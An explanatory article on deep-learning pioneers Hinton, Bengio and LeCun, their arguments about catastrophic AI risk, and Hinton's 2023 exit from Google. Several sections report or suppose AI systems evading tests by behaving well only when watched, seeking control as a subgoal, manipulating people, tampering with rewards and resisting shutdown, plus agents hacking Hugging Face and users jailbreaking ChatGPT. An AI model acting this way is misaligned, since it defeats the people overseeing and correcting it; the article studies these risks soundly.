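# Deep-learning pioneers who warn about AI, and how their warnings were received

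## Who the deep-learning pioneers are and what they warn of

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun joint winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The three had spent decades on deep learning, the technique behind today's artificial intelligence. Hinton and Bengio now say that this technology may destroy humanity, a claim LeCun calls science fiction. Forlini (2026) opens her interview with LeCun, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, by noting that he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

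These three and a few other scientists of comparable standing are the pioneers of modern deep learning, whatever their views on its dangers. The warners are the pioneers who say advanced AI could be catastrophic, chiefly Hinton and Bengio.

The pioneers know one another's work from collaborating, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain either side of their dispute. LeCun was a young researcher in Hinton's Toronto laboratory in the late 1980s. He and Bengio published a much-cited paper on machine reading of handwriting in 1998, and all three wrote a survey of deep learning for *Nature* in 2015.

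### Neural networks, training and deep learning

Ordinary software follows steps written by a programmer, while machine-learning systems learn from examples. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation for lay readers, *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), cites the task of naming the objects in a picture, which is too vague for anyone to write out as instructions.

Most machine learning today uses an artificial neural network, which its inventors modelled loosely on the brain. It consists of nodes, each holding a number, and connections between them, each with a strength called a weight. A node multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, then adds up the results. In the simplest networks, the node switches on if the sum is above some cutoff and otherwise stays off. For example, if two active nodes, each with the value 1,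 feed a third through weights of 0.6 and −0.9, the sum is −0.3, so with a cutoff of zero the third node stays off.

Designers usually arrange the nodes in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. The output layer holds the answer, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". One or more hidden layers lie between them. Deep learning is the training of deep networks, which have many hidden layers.

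Training means finding weights that give good answers. The network starts with weights that are more or less random, so its first answers are worthless. The training program feeds in an example whose right answer it already has, and computes an error *D*, a measure of how far the output lies from that answer. It then works out, for every weight *w*, how much *D* would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. In calculus this quantity is the partial derivative ∂*D*/∂*w*. Finally it moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

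new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*D*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this over a vast number of examples, until the network gives good answers even on examples outside the training set.

The Academy notes that the physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 nodes and 435 connections, with fewer than 500 parameters (adjustable numbers) in total. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can have more than a trillion parameters.

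Engineers choose the examples, the measure of error and the size of the network, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and they cannot simply read those rules from a trillion numbers. They have to find out after training whether the system has learned the behaviour they wanted or something that merely scored well. This matters a great deal for all of the pioneers' warnings.

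### What each of them contributed

When Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, neural networks were in disrepute, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. Three years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published an influential book on what simple networks could not do. Their best-known example is "one or the other but not both", where a node should switch on only if exactly one of its two inputs is on. A network with no hidden layer cannot do this, because if each input alone pushes the sum over the cutoff, the two together push it higher still. Adding one hidden node solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends a strong negative signal that cancels them. But nobody in the field had a practical way to train networks with hidden nodes.

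Hinton's best-known contribution came in 1986, when he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers. Backpropagation is an efficient way of computing all the derivatives ∂*D*/∂*w* in one sweep, starting at the output layer and working back. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) that the three "reinvented" a scheme others had already applied to related problems, and that their more important achievement was to show that networks trained this way could do tasks that were impossible without a hidden layer.

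Networks with many layers remained very hard to train, and many researchers lost interest during the 1990s, but Hinton did not. In 2006 he and his colleagues found a way to prepare a deep network one layer at a time before training it as a whole. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won over the wider field with their result in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture. Their program missed the right label on about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up.

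The Toronto program was a convolutional network, the design LeCun is famous for. Such a network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so it can detect a pattern such as an edge or a corner wherever it appears. This takes far fewer weights than connecting every pixel to every node. The idea drew on earlier work by Kunihiko Fukushima. LeCun and his coworkers trained these networks by backpropagation, and from the mid-1990s several American banks used them to read the handwritten digits on checks.

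Bengio worked on convolutional networks with LeCun, but his most consequential work concerns language. In the early 2000s he and his colleagues in Montreal built a neural language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It represented each word as a list of numbers and adjusted those lists in training, so that words with similar uses ended up with similar lists. In 2014 his group added attention to translation networks, which let them give more weight to the words that matter most at each step. Today's chatbots are built on both ideas.

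Others also contributed to this work. The Academy credits Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, with an important 1990s network for speech and language.

### What the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize reward

The three won the Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep networks a critical part of computing, according to the official citation reproduced in the ACM SIGAI notice *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). At the time, Hinton was also a vice president at Google (ACM, 2019) and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook, and both held university posts.

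In October 2024 Hinton won his second great honour, the Nobel Prize in Physics, which he shared with Hopfield for discoveries and inventions that "enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). Hopfield was honoured for his 1982 network, which stores patterns and can restore a damaged one. Hinton was honoured mainly for the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Terrence Sejnowski and others between 1983 and 1985. It assigns an energy *E* to every possible state of the network and makes low-energy states more probable. The probability follows a formula from nineteenth-century physics and is proportional to *e* raised to the power −*E*/*T*, where *T* acts as a temperature. Training adjusts the weights until states resembling the examples become the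 probable ones, and the machine can then produce new examples of the same kind. The Academy acknowledges that the machine was at first of limited practical use. Hinton used a simplified version in his 2006 work.

Both prize committees judged existing results and did not assess claims about where AI is going. Hinton's warnings were famous by October 2024, but the Academy's scientific paper for the prize does not discuss them. It ends with the thought that the future of deep learning depends on how "we humans choose" to use it, whereas Hinton worries that people may not remain the ones who choose.

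The awards are good evidence that the pioneers understand how these systems work. No award committee has assessed their judgment about how a machine more capable than its makers would behave, or about whether companies and governments would restrain it in time.

### Existential risk, loss of control and other harms

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend, and people can no longer correct the systems or shut them down.

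Bengio gave CBS News an analogy for how loss of control might begin (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). In it, drivers are rewarded for arriving sooner, and police place detectors along the road to stop them speeding. The drivers find out where the detectors are and slow down only there. Very clever drivers might tamper with the detectors. He thinks AI training already works this way, in that developers reward systems for succeeding at a task and test them for bad behaviour, and the systems behave well when they can tell they are being tested.

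In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was not a full loss of control, which requires both halves of the definition, because OpenAI could still stop its agents. Bengio treats the incident as a sign that the danger is closer than he had thought. LeCun denies that it met even the first half of the definition. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed the badly built enclosures that were supposed to contain them.

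People might recover from a loss of control over AI, so it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could also happen without a loss of control, if a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible used a perfectly obedient system to do it. This is why Bengio told CBS News that solving the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that does what people intend, would not be enough, because humans could still use very powerful systems against each other.

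These pioneers also warn of much more ordinary harms, which reports of their views do not always distinguish from extinction. Hinton distinguishes the danger of a very capable AI that no longer needs us from the danger of people misusing AI. In a podcast interview that Tom's Guide quotes in *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he said that misuse accounted for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks".

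Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, as in fraud or a cyberattack. Disinformation, the spread of convincing false text and images, is usually a form of misuse. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision in each case, and they could do terrible damage even when they work exactly as their commanders wish. AI could also cause unemployment without malfunctioning or being used maliciously. Hinton expects it to cause a great deal of unemployment and raise profits, and he blames the capitalist system for that rather than AI.

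Large accidents fall in between. In a November 2026 interview with the *Guardian*, Geoffrey Hinton compared the Hugging Face attack to Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant in 1979, according to the Romanian news service Știrile ProTV (*„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*). He predicted an AI equivalent of Chernobyl that year or the next, giving the example of a temporary failure of financial or energy systems. Such a failure would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe, and it would be only indirect evidence that one was coming.

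### Where the three stand in late 2026

Hinton, 78, is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. He rejects the label "doomer" and thinks AI could bring a wonderful future, but he also sees a real possibility that it will destroy humanity. Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, gives his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. People in the field informally call such a figure a p(doom), meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe, and there is no agreed method for making one.

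Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026). Bengio wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop the development of ever more capable systems.

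LeCun is chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving his post as chief AI scientist at Meta. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean journalist Park Ji-eun (2026) reports his view that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, that progress will be gradual, and that with proper standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. The warners could accept the first point, which is about today's systems, so the dispute is over the other two.

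### Main events, March 2023 to November 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems; Bengio signs it and Hinton does not.
- 1 May 2023: The *New York Times* reports that Hinton has left Google.
- 30 May 2023: Hinton and Bengio sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
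- 25 July 2023: Bengio testifies on AI before a subcommittee of the United States Senate.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its government chooses Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety.
- 8 October 2024: Hinton and Hopfield win the Nobel Prize in Physics.
- January 2025: Bengio and his panel publish the first full *International AI Safety Report*.
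- June 2025: Bengio launches LawZero.
- October 2025: Hinton and Bengio sign a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support.
- November 2025: LeCun announces that he is leaving Meta to found a company.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face.
- 16 September 2026: The news agency AFP publishes an interview in which Bengio says that humanity is "losing control" of AI.
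- 1 October 2026: *Fortune* publishes Forlini's interview, in which LeCun says that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.
- 8 October 2026: Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addresses an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work.
- 12 October 2026: LeCun, in Seoul, rejects calls to slow the development of AI.
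- 20 November 2026: Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, publishes an interview in which Hinton speaks of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.
- Late November 2026: Members of the United States Congress call for curbs on AI, after Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

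## Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023

Neither Hinton nor Bengio gave warnings of this kind until 2023. Ford (2018) asked both men about superintelligent machines for *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, and each thought people had more urgent things to worry about.

### What they believed in 2018

Ford asked Hinton when a machine might hold a wide-ranging two-hour conversation as well as a person could. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that it would happen "in somewhere between 10 and 100 years", and a very small probability that it would happen before the end of the next decade. He expected reasoning to come late, after neural networks had overtaken people at many other things. He also told Ford that global nuclear war and a disgruntled graduate student making an extremely lethal and contagious virus were existential threats "much bigger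 than AI". His worries about AI were weapons that kill without a person in the loop and the manipulation of voters.

Bengio was blunter when Ford raised the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about superintelligent AI. He said he was not concerned, and he called such scenarios science fiction, as LeCun does today, and "not compatible with how we build AI right now". He thought it fine for some people to study the question, but he feared that the question drew attention away from killer robots, political advertising and biased data, which governments could act on immediately. The forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, written no later than January 2016, already lists him, LeCun and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng as sceptical that AI capable of causing human extinction was imminent.

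Bengio had told Ford that things might be different in a few decades, but that he had no idea. He could therefore change his mind in 2023 without giving up a principle, by deciding that the change could come much sooner.

### What set off the change

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. His view shifted during 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much larger amounts of data. One of the models that impressed him was PaLM, built by Google, where he worked half-time. According to the University of Toronto, he changed his mind because models such as ChatGPT and PaLM were advancing rapidly and because digital systems can copy themselves and share information. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told *MIT Technology Review*, as Fortune (2023) reported. He now thought these systems were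 very close to human intelligence and would go far beyond it.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, mattered because AI had not gained abilities in the order Hinton expected. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton said at a conference that May that such models were starting to do commonsense reasoning. He had expected that ability to come late.

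Trying ChatGPT in early 2023 led Bengio to change his mind. Pomeroy and Whiting (2026), who interviewed him for the World Economic Forum, trace his present work to that experience. He went through a period of deep anxiety, but he also published his reasons for changing his mind.

Many of their colleagues moved in the same direction. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the median respondent to a large 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

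A surprise like this is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it isn't evidence that it would be hard to control. Hinton and Bengio each needed a further argument for that, and their arguments differ.

### Hinton's comparison of computers and brains

Large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet Hinton estimates that they know about a thousand times as much as any one person. To him, this suggested that backpropagation, the procedure that trains them, might be better than the one the brain uses. In 2018 he had told Ford that the brain might not use backpropagation, and had concluded that whatever it did use would be worth trying in machines. In 2023 he still suspected that the brain used a different method, but now thought it might be a worse one.

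The puzzle is weaker evidence for backpropagation than it looks, because the models have read vastly more than any person. Someone who has read a thousand times as many books will know more, even with a worse memory. To show that backpropagation is the better learning procedure, Hinton would have to compare how much people and models learn from the same amount of experience. People do rather well on that comparison, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a chatbot needs. Bengio grants that evolution has given brains useful learning tricks that current AI systems lack.

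But how did the models come to read so much? Here Hinton is on much firmer ground. Engineers can make many identical copies of a network and run them on different computers, each reading different text. Every copy works out how it would like to change each weight. The copies then exchange these proposals, and all of them apply the average:

change in *w* = (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a particular weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model. One copy trains on medical text, which would raise the weight by 0.04, and the other trains on legal text, which would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. After they do this for every weight, each copy has learned something from both texts, although it trained on only one. In another article, Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told the BBC it was as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever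 one person learned something, everybody automatically knew it".

People cannot share what they learn by copying connection strengths. Those strengths are useful only in the network they belong to, and no two brains have the same wiring, so a physicist's would be of no use to anyone else. The physicist has to talk, and the student has to adjust her own connections until she can give similar answers.

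Hinton likes to put numbers on the difference. He takes a sentence to carry about 100 bits of information, according to a summary of one of his talks, TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*. Take a network with a trillion weights and store each as a 16-bit number:

10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 1.6 × 10¹¹ sentences

One exchange between copies therefore carries as many bits as 160 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 25,000 years to say them all.

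Hinton's own figures vary widely. In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says copies exchange about a trillion bits, or 10 billion sentences. In the abstract of a 2025 lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, digital networks are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". These figures are illustrations of scale, not measurements, and they compare how much the two channels can carry rather than how much the receiver learns. Many of the weight changes will be tiny or will duplicate what other copies propose, while a short sentence can teach a great deal to a listener who already knows the subject.

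Yet the gap is so large that the argument holds even if very few of the bits are useful. If only one in a million were, a single exchange would still convey as much as 160,000 sentences, or roughly two dozen books. A better objection is that pooling helps only with learning that copies can do in parallel. Ten thousand copies can read a library quickly, but they would still have to wait two years for the results of a two-year drug trial.

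A digital network can outlive its hardware, because anyone who has stored the weights can load them into another computer. Hinton calls this immortality, adding that "it's not for us". Digital computation also takes far more energy than the brain does. Bengio puts the human brain at about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 chips of the kind used to train large models at about a million, enough to run some 80,000 brains. Analog hardware, which like the brain computes with the physical properties of its own parts, could use much less energy, but each machine's weights would suit only that machine. Hinton notes in a talk abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation that no one has found a learning procedure for analog hardware that scales as well as backpropagation. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

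### Why a system with goals might seek control

This would show at most that machines may come to know and understand more than people. Greater knowledge alone doesn't make something dangerous, since a library also holds more than any of its readers. Hinton's second argument is about goals.

Unlike people, AI has no built-in motives such as finding food and staying alive. Brown reports that Hinton worries somebody will give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal that a person has set. Developers have a strong reason to do so, because an assistant that cannot plan is not very useful. Hinton argues that a capable system would soon find that gaining more control "is a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals".

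An AI agent whose only instruction is to keep a company's website running would do better with a larger budget, more passwords, and some assurance that nobody will switch it off. Nobody gave the agent a desire for power, but these things are useful for its job and would be just as useful for almost any other.

Hinton adds that keeping such systems away from the physical world would not help much. They could learn to manipulate people by reading Machiavelli and every novel ever written, he says, and could then persuade us to pull any levers that they could not reach themselves.

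It is almost self-evident that control is useful for most goals, but whether a trained system would pursue it depends on what its training rewarded. If the task is small and the training penalised every step beyond the system's permissions, seizing control may be a poor way to succeed. But the penalty may only have taught the system to avoid detection, as in Bengio's analogy of the speeding drivers. LeCun rejects Hinton's inference altogether. Hinton's argument gives a reason to look for control-seeking in trained systems, but not an estimate of how often to expect it.

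### Bengio's argument about rogue AI

In May 2023 Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, laid out his own argument almost in the manner of a proof. Hinton commented on the draft. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

- **Definition:** A potentially rogue AI is an autonomous system that *could* behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity.
- **Hypothesis 1:** Human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines.
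- **Hypothesis 2:** A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because of its other technical advantages.
- **Claim 1:** Given both hypotheses, someone could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals, including subgoals of those people give it.
- **Claim 2:** Such an AI is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
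- **Claim 3:** Given both hypotheses, someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers know the principles of superintelligence.

Bengio thinks that anyone who rejects the first hypothesis must believe either that human intelligence has a supernatural element or that it depends on the material it is made of, so that no computer could reproduce it. He supports the second hypothesis with Hinton's point about copies and by noting that an AI system can read the whole internet. For Claim 1, he relies on reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards and already produces goal-directed behaviour. For Claim 2, he gives the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus that decimates the population, because people are the main obstacle and its instructions did not explain clearly enough what counted as harm.

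The argument is valid, or nearly so, but its conclusion is modest. Claim 2 is, as Bengio writes, "basically a consequence" of the definitions, since a system that is cleverer than everyone and has no firm commitment to human welfare could obviously do terrible harm. Claim 3 is also only about what could happen. Bengio raises this objection himself, and answers that nobody yet knows how to align such a system and that the gap in power between it and us would magnify even a slight misalignment. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

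The rest of the essay is about how this possibility might become real. The simplest way is deliberate misuse by someone who wants to commit mass murder and has the technical knowledge. Bengio notes that users took only a few months to get around ChatGPT's restrictions on racist and violent speech by prompting it. Because a human supplies the goal, this danger exists even if machines have no urge to dominate.

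An AI could also become dangerous by accident. A military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computers might come to treat people as obstacles. Or a system might discover how to tamper with its own reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever for a jolt of pleasure until it starves. Such a system might pursue little except continued reward, and anyone who could turn it off would be an obstacle. Bengio compares this with corporations. Society wants useful goods from them and tells them to maximise profit within the law, but some lobby to change the law.

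Finally, competition could produce rogue AI even if no one makes a dramatic mistake. Thousands of developers keep altering their systems and copying whatever works best. If more autonomous systems win wars and market share, this process will favour autonomy, whether or not individual developers want it.

All three stories have a gap. By the time anyone can build a superintelligent rogue, other people will presumably have very capable AI too, and they can use it for defence. Catastrophe would follow only if attack is easier than defence or the rogue has a long head start. Attack may well be easier in some domains, since one person can release a virus but vaccinating the world takes a great many. But this needs a detailed argument about biology and computer security, which the essay does not include.

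A month later, Bengio (2023) answered more objections in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". To those who thought superhuman AI was far off, he replied that many experts believed it could arrive within a few years, though it could also take decades. He now included safe AI systems among the possible means of protecting humanity. That October, "Managing AI Risks", which he and Hinton co-wrote with others, argued that there was "no fundamental reason" for progress to stop once AI had caught up with people, given that AI systems can work faster than people and developers can replicate them by the millions.

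### Which steps are technical and which are conjecture

Weight sharing is within both men's expertise, and researchers do not seriously dispute it. Developers already train large networks this way. Bengio's first hypothesis is also widely accepted. He ties it to the view that consciousness also comes down to computation, but his argument doesn't need that view, because a machine that solves the problems brains solve could outplan us without being conscious.

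Hinton's suggestion that backpropagation is better than the brain's way of learning is a hypothesis from an expert who has spent his career on the subject. But nobody has established how the brain adjusts its connections, so he is comparing backpropagation with an unknown process.

Hinton and Bengio's expertise cannot lend much authority to the new dates they forecast. In 2018 they understood neural networks as well as anyone alive, yet both were badly wrong about the next five years. They erred by expecting too little progress, which is not reassuring, but forecasters who have once underestimated progress may also overcorrect.

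The last steps from a very capable system with the wrong goals to the end of human control depend on computer security, biology, military affairs and the competence of governments, and expertise in deep learning gives nobody special knowledge of these. Both men have been fairly open about this. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, Hinton said at the University of Toronto in October 2023 that AI systems would take over, but called this "my best guess and I hope I'm wrong". Bengio told David Remnick in a WNYC Studios interview that the risk was real but that "we don't understand well enough" how it might come about.

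In his May essay, Bengio proposes a ban on autonomous AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which follows fairly directly from his argument. He also proposes reducing the number of potential mass murderers through worldwide mental health care, a large reduction in inequality and a political order without armies. These may be good ideas, but his expertise in neural networks is no particular reason to trust his judgment on them.

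### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In a letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because of "profound risks to society and humanity". GPT-4 had come out eight days earlier. Mannie (2023) counted at least 1,000 technology leaders and AI experts who backed the call, and by early May more than 27,000 people, including Bengio, had signed.

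Hinton did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He also doubted that a pause could happen, and the laboratories did not pause. In May he said that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while Google was competing with Microsoft and the United States with China.

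The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May, which both men signed, asked for much less than the March letter. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it gave no probability, date or policy. That is partly why the heads of leading AI companies, whose work the March letter would have interrupted, could sign it too. A signature therefore shows that a person took the risk seriously in May 2023, but not how likely they thought extinction was or what they wanted done.

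Hinton's signature shows a little more. The statement placed AI next to nuclear war and pandemics, and five years earlier he had told Ford that nearly the same two threats were much bigger than AI.

### How the new forecasts have fared

Hinton's 2018 forecast has held up poorly, as he acknowledges. "I didn't think we'd get here in only 40 years," he told CBS News in 2025, according to TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*. His revised forecast is harder to test. In May 2023 he estimated, with little confidence, that AI would overtake human intelligence in five to twenty years. That range begins in 2028, so nothing that happened before the end of 2026 could refute it. Bengio's range, from a few years to decades, is even harder to test.

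In May 2023 Bengio wrote that language models had little or no agency, but that developers could turn them into goal-driven systems. His evidence was Auto-GPT, a program that made a chatbot set itself one task after another, though it mostly worked poorly. Three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether or not their behaviour is evidence of a loss of control, chatbots had become capable agents as quickly as he feared. According to The Singju Post, Bengio now argues from current growth curves that AI could reach human-level planning much sooner than many expect.

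In October 2026 Hinton went further, telling the *Telegraph* that today's systems may already be more intelligent than people and that they are conscious, according to the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. His evidence for consciousness was research in which AI systems changed their behaviour when they detected that someone was testing them. That ability matters a great deal for safety, but detecting a test is not obviously the same as experiencing it. His 2023 arguments don't depend on AI being conscious.

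The question of whether AI has already overtaken us is also imprecise. Hinton told Ford in 2018 that neural networks would become much better than people at some things while remaining a lot worse at others. If that is still so, his forecast may not come true on any single date.

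## Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton reached his new view while he was still working at Google. He had joined the company in 2013, aged 65, after it paid $44 million for a small firm he had set up with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. In a 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he explained that he has a son with learning difficulties and wanted several million dollars so that his son would never end up on the street. An online course had earned him nothing, so he decided "to sell myself to a big company". Ten years later he was a vice president and engineering fellow, and he still divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto.

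### The announcement

Hinton gave notice in the spring of 2023. In *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, published in the *New York Times* on 1 May, Metz (2023) wrote that he had done so "last month". This should mean April, but Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* gives the month as March. On 27 April, Hinton spoke by telephone with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He declined to discuss the details of the call publicly.

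Metz interviewed Hinton that same week at his home in Toronto. By the time the article appeared, Hinton was at his other home in north London, where the interviewer for The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023) met him ten minutes after the news broke. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that the company remained "committed to a responsible approach to A.I." and was still learning about emerging risks while "innovating boldly". In the remarks Metz quoted, Dean neither accepted nor disputed Hinton's forecast.

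Hinton objected to the article within hours. "Cade Metz implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google," he wrote on Twitter, in a post that appears in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*. He said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton's complaint was only partly fair. Metz wrote that Hinton left so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, which is nearly what Hinton wrote in his post. But Metz also reported that Hinton had been reluctant to criticise companies before he quit, and a reader could easily conclude that he now meant to do so.

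Hinton had also been harder on Google in the interview than he was on Twitter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023), he told the *Times* that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, and that its contest with Microsoft might now be impossible to stop. He reconciled the two views when he spoke to The Spectator, saying that Google had kept its chatbots to itself while it led the field, but that once OpenAI and Microsoft had joined forces "there was no choice". His explanation both praises and excuses Google. If a company can be cautious only while no competitor is catching up, its good conduct offers little protection, and that is a large part of what worries Hinton about the industry.

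Some Google employees did not share Hinton's good opinion of the company. Popular Science mentioned his post alongside a Bloomberg report from the previous month, in which employees described what many of them saw as ethical lapses in the company's AI work.

### What the headlines made of it

Many of the first day's stories retold Metz's article, often in stronger terms. The Daily Beast's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Quits Google With a Dire Warning* is typical. VentureBeat reported that Hinton resigned over ethical fears, and Popular Science that he left "to more freely criticize the industry he helped create". None of these accounts is false, but together they suggest that he walked out in protest at his employer, which he spent much of the week denying. In *We’ve discovered the secret of immortality*, an interview by Hern (2023) for the *Guardian*, the denial was both the first thing he said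 and the last. "The media would love to spin me as 'a disgruntled Google employee'," Hinton told him.

Some retellings were inaccurate. The Daily Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google* attributed the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" to Hinton, but it comes from the March open letter, which he had not signed. Metz had reported that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work, but the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* said he "regretted his work".

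The headlines also left out what Hinton said in AI's favour. He told the BBC that in the shorter term he expected many more benefits than risks, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff".

Some coverage at the time was careful. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) gave Hinton's denial in its second paragraph. According to the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023), Google said that Hinton had "retired", which was also accurate, though less dramatic.

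### What "quit to warn" leaves out

Hinton openly cited his age as a reason for leaving Google, telling the BBC that week, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." He gave The Spectator three reasons. The first was age, because technical work means remembering many fine details and he was finding that harder. He also wanted to praise Google and thought his praise would be more credible from outside the company. Finally, he wanted to be free of the self-censorship that he considers inevitable in any organisation, even one that does not tell its staff what to say.

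Two years later, Hinton was blunter in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He said his "main reason" for leaving was that he was 75 and wanted to retire. He was making many more mistakes when he programmed, which he found very annoying. He said his wish to speak freely affected only the exact timing, because he was due to speak at a conference organised by *MIT Technology Review*. He appeared there two days after the *Times* article, and MIT Sloan quotes him as saying, "I'm sounding the alarm".

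These accounts do not quite agree. In his post of 1 May 2023, the only reason Hinton gave for leaving was the dangers of AI. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he said his purpose was to "blow the whistle". The 2025 version is a recollection, but it is the least flattering of the three, and he had no obvious reason to play down his own sacrifice. Most likely, he would have retired at about that time anyway, and his fears determined the exact date and made his retirement a public event.

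"Blow the whistle" is a loose description of what Hinton did. A whistleblower normally discloses wrongdoing that an organisation has hidden, but Hinton disclosed none and made a point of saying that he had no complaint about Google.

Google had not silenced him either. He says the company encouraged him to stay and told him he could do whatever he liked on AI safety. In a CBS interview broadcast that March, while he still worked at Google, he called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

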